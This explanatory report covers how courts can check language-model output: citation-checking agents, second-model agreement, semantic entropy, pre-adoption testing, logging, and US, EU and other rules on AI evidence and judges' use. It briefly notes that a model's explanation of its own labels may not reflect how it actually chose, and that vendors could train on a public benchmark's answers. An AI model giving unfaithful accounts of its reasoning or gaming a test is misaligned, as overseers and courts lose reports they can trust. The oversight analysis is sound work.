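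Precision would be lower on most real briefs, because they contain a smaller share of wrong citations than the benchmark, where about a quarter are wrong. If the agents raised false alarms on sound citations as often as they did in the test, then on a brief with 100 citations, two of them bad, GPT-5 would produce about 40 false alarms while finding one or two real errors. Opus 4.8 would produce about six false alarms. These estimates are rough because one citation can set off separate alarms for its name, quotation and page number. Even so, someone should check an alarm before a judge orders a lawyer to explain the citation.

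### Decisions behind a paywall

The trouble arose partly because the agents could not always get the documents. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. The official page numbers often come from a commercial publisher's edition, so a free copy may lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results on pincites.

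The test excerpts also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Opus 4.8 flagged 14. The better agents checked other sources before deciding. When GPT-5 could not find "2006 WL 644442", the Westlaw number of a South Carolina decision, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case by that number.

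More computing power would not solve this problem, though it might reduce some others. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit before it had finished checking more than a third of the errors it missed. It also wasted steps by repeating failed searches. The limit would be a bigger problem for long briefs, and the longest one that Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and over 1,000 citations.

Access is less of a problem in Canada because CanLII, a non-profit database, publishes judgments from all Canadian courts for free. A Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson add in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII bars automated agents, so a person still has to do the search.

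One proposal is for courts to screen filings with software at or before filing. That would catch many invented citations before an opponent spends hours on them. It could also harm a tenant whose real citation is missing from the free databases, since she may have no way to prove that the case exists. The court should therefore have a clerk with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription check each flagged citation before rejecting anything.

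### Does the case support the claim?

GPT-5 scored 83.2% on content misrepresentation, which suggests that a model can do some of the reading needed to find misrepresented authorities. But the researchers created many of the test errors by changing the meaning of a sentence, and a lawyer's misuse of a case can be subtler. For example, a decision may support the stated rule only for a different kind of party or at a different stage of the case.

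A model may also choose the nearest authority when none fits. Demir examined this weakness using CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American opinions that cite a case and give its holding in brackets. Each question removes the holding and offers five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five fits, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions he also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

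In one passage, a court declined to create a remedy that looked fairer in hindsight. The right holding was missing from the options, and all six generative models chose one about remedies that a party had sought too late. The table compares their overall results with those of two "decision models", which return only probabilities.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
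|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Asking a model how confident it is in an answer is of limited help. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 91% in its wrong choices when none of the holdings offered was right. Demir could reduce the errors by rejecting answers with confidence below 90%, but a court would need to test the model on questions with known answers to find a cut-off that works.

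Checking answers against a second model was more useful. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini, the best of the generative models, only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and otherwise sent the question to a person. On 3,720 questions, this reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% and added about 1% to the computing cost. But needless reviews, where a person had to check even though the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

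Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on k, the harm of a wrong citation divided by the harm of a needless review. Measured in needless reviews, the total harm per 100 questions is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. The two are equal when k is about 1.1, so the second model is worth using if a wrong citation does even slightly more harm than a needless review, as it nearly always will in legal filings. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half of the questions to a person, which reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less but saves a court little of the reading.

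The remaining 9.4% are questions on which both models chose the same wrong holding. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two lawyers who have each read the case. The models in this test saw only the passage that cites the case and the candidate holdings, not the cited opinion itself.

Demir's paper is a single-author preprint. Most of the generative models are small and inexpensive, and he ran those at the lowest reasoning setting above none. Larger models with more time to reason might do better, although earlier research on abstention gives no assurance of that. He also chose to make the right holding missing in 31% of questions. If it were missing less often, the models would produce fewer wrong citations overall. The results support using a second model to decide which cases a clerk should read first, but they do not show that the clerk can skip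 the rest.

### Asking the same question again

When a court has access to the program, its staff can repeat a question and measure how far the answers differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes this method in detail. The researchers collect ten answers and use another model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Then they calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with this method.

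Suppose a clerk asks ten times how much notice a landlord must give to end a monthly tenancy. Seven answers mean 30 days, two mean 60 days and one means 14 days. If p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The score is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten that all differ in meaning score about 2.30. If the score is 0.80, the clerk should look up the statute, even though the majority answer may be right.

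Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 for picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for a method that measured the spread of exact wordings. The version that uses only the text did about as well as the one that uses the model's internal probabilities, so an outsider can apply it. But the method can group answers wrongly. When one model gave the year of an event in some answers and the exact date in others, the method treated the model as uncertain, although the answers did not conflict.

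Longer texts take more work to check. Farquhar and colleagues split each of GPT-4's short biographies into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question. With two questions per claim, a brief with 40 claims would need 240 new answers. The method also seems to work less well on long answers, judging by Obeso and colleagues' results.

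The main errors that semantic entropy misses are those the model makes every time. If the legislature has changed the notice period from 30 to 60 days and the model learned the old law, ten answers to the same question may all be 30 days. The entropy is then 0 even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The problem is common in law. Liu and colleagues checked holdings from *Large Legal Fictions* that had passed a consistency test and found that most were false.

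Repeating a query may work better for checking references. In Naser's tests, databases confirmed 88.9% of the academic references that a model gave in at least two of three runs, but only 28.6% of those it gave once. When different models were compared, the databases confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, 87.4% of those that two gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Real works appear in many models' training data, while each model tends to invent different ones.

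The low figures probably exaggerate the share of inventions. Naser required a close match with a database record, and more than half of the references he counted as hallucinated were near-matches that he thinks are likely to be real papers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with case citations, for which one lookup takes less work and is more conclusive than three runs. Repeating a prompt is more useful for checking a statement that no database lists, or whether a proposed decision would change on another run, as many did in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment. A court can seldom do this with a party's brief, because it does not know the prompt.

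### Trying out a tool before adopting it

All these methods check one document or answer at a time. A court that plans to use a tool for thousands of cases also needs to know how often the tool will fail, and the vendor's error rates may not apply locally. In the experiment by Curran and colleagues, for example, the same models made more errors about Sydney law than about Los Angeles law.

A court could best run a local test on its own closed cases, with answers its lawyers have agreed on beforehand. The test should include questions with no good answer. Demir points out that an authority can be missing because a later court overruled it, because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or because it never existed. The court could write some questions of each kind and count how often the tool detects the problem.

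When a court tests a model on old cases, it should also change the names, since the model may have learned the published results. Demir replaced every case name and citation in a sample of his passages with fictitious ones. The models' accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so they did not depend much on recognising the cases. Another model did the rewriting, and 94 of its 500 attempts failed an automatic check, mostly because it had changed too much of the passage. A court that uses a model to prepare its tests therefore has to check the tests too.

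The court can also run pairs of files that differ in one fact, like the Ohio and Honduras files described earlier. For an eviction tool, it could prepare three sets:

- In one set, the changed fact should not matter, such as the tenant's birthplace or which side's argument comes first. The result should stay the same.
- In another, it should matter. The landlord gives notice 30 days ahead in one file and 29 days ahead in the other, where the law requires 30. The result should change.
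- The last set contains identical copies, which show how often the result changes by chance.

Suppose the result changes in 12 of 200 pairs of cases that differ only in birthplace, and in 11 of 200 identical pairs. That difference is too small to show that birthplace matters, although the test could have missed a small effect. If one notice in each of 200 other pairs is a day short and the tool overlooks this in 40 of them, it should not be used to check deadlines. A court needs both tests, because a tool that always ruled for the tenant would pass the birthplace test.

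A clean result can give false comfort if the test is small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, deal with the same problem in medicine, where a small trial of a new treatment may find no harm. If n independent checks find no errors, the highest error rate that is still consistent with the result is

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

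Here α is the accepted risk that the true rate is above the limit, usually 5%. If 300 checks find no errors, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A tool with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 checks about one time in 20.

| Checks without an error | Error rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same answers by dividing 3 by the number of checks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 test files involve people without lawyers, the error rate for them could still be nearly 10%. Even at an error rate of 1%, a court that used the tool on 20,000 filings a year could have 200 errors.

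The formula is valid only if the checks are independent and resemble the court's real work. Errors can cluster within a brief, so ten citations from one brief are not ten independent checks. Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next, so the court would have to repeat at least part of the test after each update.

Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies test citation checkers on the LePhantomCite benchmark before buying them. Competing products would then be given the same test, though it uses planted errors in short excerpts. Because the benchmark is public, a vendor could train its product on the answers, so a court should keep some local test cases private.

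The choice of tool also depends on the court. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) suggests that a busy court with many unrepresented litigants may want simple checks for obviously false citations, while an appeal court may want tools that examine legal arguments. Thomson Reuters sells such tools, and its report rests on 17 interviews, so this is informed opinion rather than measurement. Still, a court with few staff probably has more to gain from a lookup that raises few false alarms than from an agent that finds more errors but also raises many false alarms.

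### What to record

If a problem comes to light months later, a reviewer can study only what somebody kept. The saved output from Perplexity, for example, would probably have settled whether the invented *Cousins* decision in Judge Wingate's order came from there. A useful log has six parts:

| What to keep | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|
| The prompt, with attached files and any earlier conversation | See what staff asked and whether the question suggested an answer |
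| The model's name and exact version, with the date | Find out which test results apply to it |
| The settings, such as temperature, seed, reasoning level and web search | Try to run the request again |
| The retrieved documents, as the model received them | Compare the answer with its supposed sources |
| The complete output, including any reasoning the program displayed | Find out whether an error came from the program or from a person |
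| Later edits and checks, with the names of the people responsible | See what a person changed and which authorities someone read |

Courts may neglect the last of these because it requires work after the program has finished, yet it is the best evidence of whether a judge adopted a draft or thought it through. Thomson Reuters reports that some document systems are beginning to track which text a person wrote, which a program generated and which somebody has verified. It also recommends checks when staff write the prompt, when they first read the output and before they submit the document.

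Even with a log, repeating a request may produce a different answer. A log can also contain sealed evidence or a judge's private thoughts about an undecided case, so the court has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it. The rules of procedure determine whether anyone has a legal duty to keep or disclose the log.

### Which check finds which failure

The table lists the black-box checks and the failures they can find. "Bias" here means that a fact which should not matter, such as a birthplace, changes the result.

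| Check | Fabricated citation | Misrepresented authority | Unstable answer | Bias | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | Yes, but gaps in the database cause false alarms | No | No | No | The document and a database |
| AI agent that checks citations | Nearly always, with the best agents | Often, with many false alarms | No | No | The document and the text of the opinions |
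| Agreement of a second model | Not tested | Halved wrong choices of holding in one study | Sometimes | No | Two models and a person to settle disagreements |
| A person reading the case | Yes | Usually | No | No | Legal training, time and access to the opinion |
| Repeating the question | Often, unless the model repeats the invention | Only if the answers vary | Yes | No | Access to the program and the prompt |
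| Pairs with one changed fact | No | No | Only with identical copies for comparison | Yes, for the facts tested | Access to the program and hundreds of files |
| Local trial before adoption | Estimates how often it happens | Estimates how often it happens | Yes, if the trial repeats questions | Yes, if the trial includes pairs | Closed cases with agreed answers |
| Log of each use | Helps to trace where it came from | Shows which sources the model received | Makes a re-run possible | Supplies the file for a paired test | A decision to keep records from the start |

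## What do court rules and evidence law require?

A reviewer can use a log of prompts and outputs only if someone was required to keep it and the reviewer can obtain it. American law on the use of AI in court mostly regulates the people who appear before judges, while judges themselves have mostly received advice rather than binding rules. Lawyers and litigants are responsible for what they file, and a party who offers a machine's conclusion as evidence may have to prove that it is reliable.

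### What a filer's signature covers

In American federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments have support in existing law or make a serious case for changing it. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Judges have applied the rule to filings prepared with AI, although it doesn't mention AI.

In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation suit, a defence lawyer cited "A.M. v. City of New York, 2022 WL 17543173", which does not exist. He admitted that he had used an AI tool to find cases and had not checked them. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Judge Margo Brodie found a violation of Rule 11, which requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. She imposed no sanction. The rule allows sanctions but does not require them, and a magistrate judge had already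 warned the lawyer.

Rule 11 lets an opponent audit the filing but not how the lawyer produced it. The rule does not require signers to keep their prompts. A judge who wants to know what happened has to order an explanation, and may get a vague one, as Magistrate Judge Gorenstein did in *Jimenez-Fogarty*. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate that it collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, so there is no official count of how often judges use the rule.

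Since 2023 some judges have issued their own orders on AI. One of the first came from Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, who required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. Opponents can use such certifications to decide which filings to check first. But the certifications depend on lawyers answering honestly, and they become less informative as publishers build AI into ordinary research and writing software, because nearly every lawyer will then have to disclose using it.

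The Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate like this in November 2023 and dropped it in June 2024, concluding that existing duties were enough. Its notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), on forms for certain bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on the discipline of lawyers. According to The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026), the court has corrected the mistake and nothing suggests that AI caused it. The same article notes that Illinois advises against requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in pleadings.

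Newer rules focus on whether someone checked the citations. The table draws on Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), Demir, and the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026).

| Rule | What the signer answers for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit Rule 46.5 | A person has independently verified that the authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate and that each authority supports its point | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
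| Texas amendments | The citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | The court took comments until 1 September 2026 and had issued no final order by 1 December |
| State Bar of California's change to the rule on candour | The lawyer has verified that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed |

The Tenth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. Its September 2026 draft covered only documents prepared with generative AI, but the final rule applies to every filing. That is an improvement because the court can enforce the rule without first finding out which program a lawyer used.

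The Tenth Circuit's rule also covers misrepresented authorities. Baker Botts considers the Texas version narrower because it does not address whether an authority supports the claim. This distinction may be hard to apply, because a lawyer who cites a real case for a rule it does not contain has arguably fabricated its holding.

The penalties in the Tenth Circuit include treating the affected issue as waived, striking the filing and dismissing the appeal. The National Law Review notes that waiver could lose a client a good argument, and that lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a case supports a point. It also concedes that nobody has shown that such rules improve compliance. People discover a false certificate the same way they discovered a false citation before, by looking up the case.

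### What courts have to do about their own use

On 31 July 2025, eleven days after Judge Wingate's faulty order, the judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and their staff. That October, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts described the guidance to Senator Grassley as general suggestions. It cautions against delegating case decisions to AI and recommends "extreme caution" with novel legal questions. It tells users to verify all output independently and that they remain accountable for the work. On disclosure, it recommends only that they consider whether to tell anyone they used AI, and whom to tell.

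A party cannot enforce the suggestions in the guidance, and the Administrative Office's description of it includes no requirement that judges keep their prompts. The office describes the guidance as temporary while the judiciary develops a more permanent policy.

Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The policy must ban putting confidential information into public systems and require reasonable steps to verify output and correct hallucinations. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* defines generative AI broadly, including systems with real-time access to proprietary databases, which would cover the research tools that legal publishers sell.

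California's rule covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. A separate advisory standard applies when they decide cases. The rule requires disclosure only for material for the public that consists entirely of AI output, so a draft that somebody has edited would not need it.

In 2025, the New York State Unified Court System announced an interim policy on AI use that covers all of its functions and devices (*Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*).

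In England and Wales, the senior judiciary's guidance of 31 October 2025 tells judges that they are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It accepts AI for summarising text and for administrative work but recommends against using chatbots for legal analysis or for research the judge cannot verify. It also says judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Judge McNall therefore did more than the guidance required when he described his use of Copilot in *VP Evans*.

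Colombia's Constitutional Court set a stricter rule in judgment T-323. Judges may use AI for support, such as managing documents or summarising text, but it may not replace them in assessing evidence, reasoning about the law or deciding. Judges who use AI must clearly disclose that they did, what they used it for and where its results appear in the case. Of the rules described here, this disclosure requirement comes closest to giving a party something to check. The court also ordered the council that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, and the council adopted them in December 2024.

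International bodies have recommended similar openness, but their recommendations do not bind judges. The Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in judicial systems (2018) calls for methods that outsiders can understand and audit. It also says people should know if AI has processed their case and be able to object, so that a court hears them directly. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals (2025) include transparency, auditability and human oversight among their principles.

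### The reliability test for expert evidence

Witnesses also bring language-model output into court. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute from 2024, a damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculations. He could not remember his prompt or say what sources the program had relied on. The judge asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a certain fund would have been worth 16 years later. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability.

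New York uses an older test for expert evidence. In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show four things, each more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging an expert's method. A judge could apply them if, for example, a landlord's expert had a language model sort 20,000 messages from tenants and testified that only 40 complained about the heating.

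- Testing. People can read a random sample of the messages and compare their labels with the model's. The vendor's success on medical questions or contracts would say little about tenants' messages.
- Peer review and publication. Plenty of papers test language models, but usually on other tasks and often on versions that their makers have since replaced.
- Error rate. Suppose the expert reads 300 of the 19,960 messages that the model marked as not about heating and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be 1%, so the model could have missed about 200 complaints, five times as many as it found. He would need about 1,500 checks without a mistake to show that it probably missed no more than 40.
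- Standards controlling the method. The expert should fix the prompt, the model version and the definition of a complaint in advance, and keep a record of them. The expert in *Weber* would have failed here.
- General acceptance. The question is whether specialists trust this method for this kind of task. Millions of people use chatbots, but that doesn't show that specialists do.

Judges may weigh these factors differently from case to case. None of the factors requires the expert to trace every step inside the model, so a good local test could be enough. The model's own explanation of why it labelled a message would add little, since it may not reflect how the model actually chose the label.

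Opponents may struggle to get the details they need. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) notes that only a few courts have considered which of an expert's prompts can enter the record. A party also cannot call an expert to testify that the landlord should win according to a model, because American courts leave questions of domestic law to the judge.

### When nobody testifies for the machine

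Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by not calling one. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. In Bellin's view, no evidence rule squarely prevents this (abstract reprinted in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

The title of his article proposes a "hearsay solution". Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true, and courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, doubts that a hearsay solution will work. Its chair, Furman (2026), says in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process.

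The committee instead proposed a new Rule 707. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements whenever a witness giving the same conclusion would have to. The May 2025 version, as quoted by Law360, exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments". According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

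Opponents of the proposed rule on machine evidence offered without an expert gave conflicting reasons. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence because it would seem to permit them to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

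Roth's reply seems right about the gap but not about its urgency. Furman reports that a few commenters saw no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to meet some of these objections. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

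The draft note to the rule would do more for auditors than the rule itself. It tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data suit the people involved in the case
- whether somebody has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to the system, for example through research licences
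- whether the opponent has received as much information about the process as a human expert would have to disclose.

The note also covers systems that nobody can explain, for which the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. A language model could meet this standard if somebody had tested it properly on the task.

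The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. It heard from technical and legal experts on 15 October 2026, and Baker Botts reports that they had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The draft's definition makes this distinction difficult because it includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals people have set. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Rule 707 is not law, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

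The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are items forged with generative AI and could include an invented email. A party challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fake. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with such a challenge, and the committee is not proposing the rule for now.

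Ontario may adopt rules sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposal, describes rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. Ontario's Attorney General still had to approve them in November 2026. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that the existing rules could already be sufficient.

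### Why these rules don't reach a judge's own research

Rules 702 and 707 concern evidence offered by a party. A judge who asks a chatbot about the law isn't offering evidence, so the parties get no notice and nobody has to prove the program is reliable. The official notes to the federal evidence rules describe a judge as "unrestricted" in investigating domestic law. That freedom made sense when judges read published cases, which the parties could also read.

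Ethics codes in most American states bar judges from investigating the facts of a case on their own, including online, but not from researching the law. A judge who asked ChatGPT whether a certain boiler often breaks down would risk breaking that rule, while one who asked what "substantial breach" means would be researching the law. Judge Newsom's queries about ordinary meaning are closer to legal research, though they gathered information about how people speak.

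### The EU's AI Act

European law does reach the judge's tools. The AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk and attaches duties to them.

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| A system made to help judges research or interpret the facts or the law, or apply the law to a case | High-risk |
| A similar system for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration | High-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties |
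| Anonymising decisions, staff communication and administrative tasks | Exempt as ancillary |
| Polishing the language of a judgment that a judge has already finished | Probably exempt, because it only improves completed human work |
| A lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief | Outside this category, which covers use by or for judicial authorities |

Much depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for. A company that sells a general chatbot may not have intended it for judges. If a court then adopts it for judicial work, the court itself may take on the provider's duties, which few courts are equipped to perform. It is harder to say whether this applies when a judge uses the chatbot on her own phone.

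The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation, keep it for ten years and design the system to record events automatically. The design must also allow the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, disregard its output and watch for their own tendency to over-trust it. A court that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, assess its effects on fundamental rights and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

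Someone significantly affected by the decision can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right lets her learn how the court used the system, but it doesn't entitle her to the model's weights. An explanation copied from the model would not serve that purpose.

The Act does not require a judicial tool's logs to contain every prompt and answer, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before an appeal is heard. Regulators can demand documentation and, under strict conditions, source code, but they may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial role. The parties get no such access. The Act's duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

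### Who could get the logs or the weights

A litigant in an American court who suspects that a chatbot shaped a ruling can demand documents from the opposing party and sometimes from outsiders, but courts protect judges' deliberations. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have been allowed to question a cabinet member about how he had reached a decision, and compared him to a judge. Courts have applied the same idea to judges' notes and their exchanges with law clerks. A prompt containing a judge's first thoughts about a case would probably get the same protection, although no court appears to have decided this. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover the courts.

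The privilege is justified because judges need to be able to test an idea and abandon it without explaining themselves to the losing side. That reason applies much less to the model's name, the date and the documents that a search tool retrieved, so a court could release those parts of a log and keep the prompts sealed.

The judiciary can investigate its own members. A committee looking into a misconduct complaint against a federal judge has subpoena powers, but the chief judge can dismiss a complaint that only disputes a ruling. The public learned that Perplexity and ChatGPT had been used in cases in Mississippi and New Jersey because a senator wrote to the two judges involved and they chose to answer.

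A party who wants a model's weights can subpoena the company, but a judge may cancel or limit the subpoena if it would reveal a trade secret. Secrecy helped defeat Loomis's challenge to his risk score, but in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered the maker of DNA-analysis software to let defence experts study its source code under a protective order. The defendant had a clear need to test the software because the prosecution was relying on it as evidence. A tenant with only a suspicion about her judge's research would have a much weaker claim, and she might not need the weights, since paired files can test for bias without them.

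Appeal fills only part of the gap. An appeal court can correct errors visible in the order, but it works from the record, which would not normally include the judge's prompts. The tenant would therefore have no evidence that her birthplace mattered.

### Should judges have to disclose?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure can point out that it lets the parties check. Judge Padilla, for example, printed his questions in his decision, so other people could repeat them. Disclosure may also encourage judges to check more carefully, since they know the losing side will read the transcript. It also seems unfair for a court to demand that a lawyer explain an invented case when nobody can demand the same of the court.

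The main argument against judges disclosing their use of language models is that they do not disclose who wrote the first draft or which books they read. A law clerk may draft most of an opinion, and the public assesses the opinion by its reasons. England's guidance takes this view of preparatory work. But the comparison with clerks is imperfect. A judge chooses a clerk, can question her about a draft and can keep her off a case in which she has a conflict of interest, while none of these safeguards works well with a commercial model.

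Mandatory disclosure also faces practical objections. If judges had to report every use of AI, including spelling corrections and AI summaries in a search engine, most orders would carry the same uninformative notice. Losing parties might use appeals to argue about prompts instead of law. Judges who expect this might avoid helpful tools or hide that they use them. A duty to disclose also fails when the judge does not know AI was used, as Judge Neals says happened with his intern.

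A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Judges could disclose AI use when the output contributed to a finding of fact, a statement of law or the text of an order, and say how they checked it. They could keep the full log under seal in case a higher court needs it. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a rule would reduce errors, and it would still depend on judges' honesty.

The timing of a judge's disclosure of AI use may matter as much as its content. A notice in the final order arrives after the decision has taken effect. Some California judges publish tentative rulings, which the parties can criticise at a hearing before the judge decides. In Mississippi, showing a draft to both sides would probably have exposed the invented plaintiffs, even if the judge had said nothing about AI. Sharing drafts would add delay, however, and there may be no time for it when a party urgently requests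 a restraining order.
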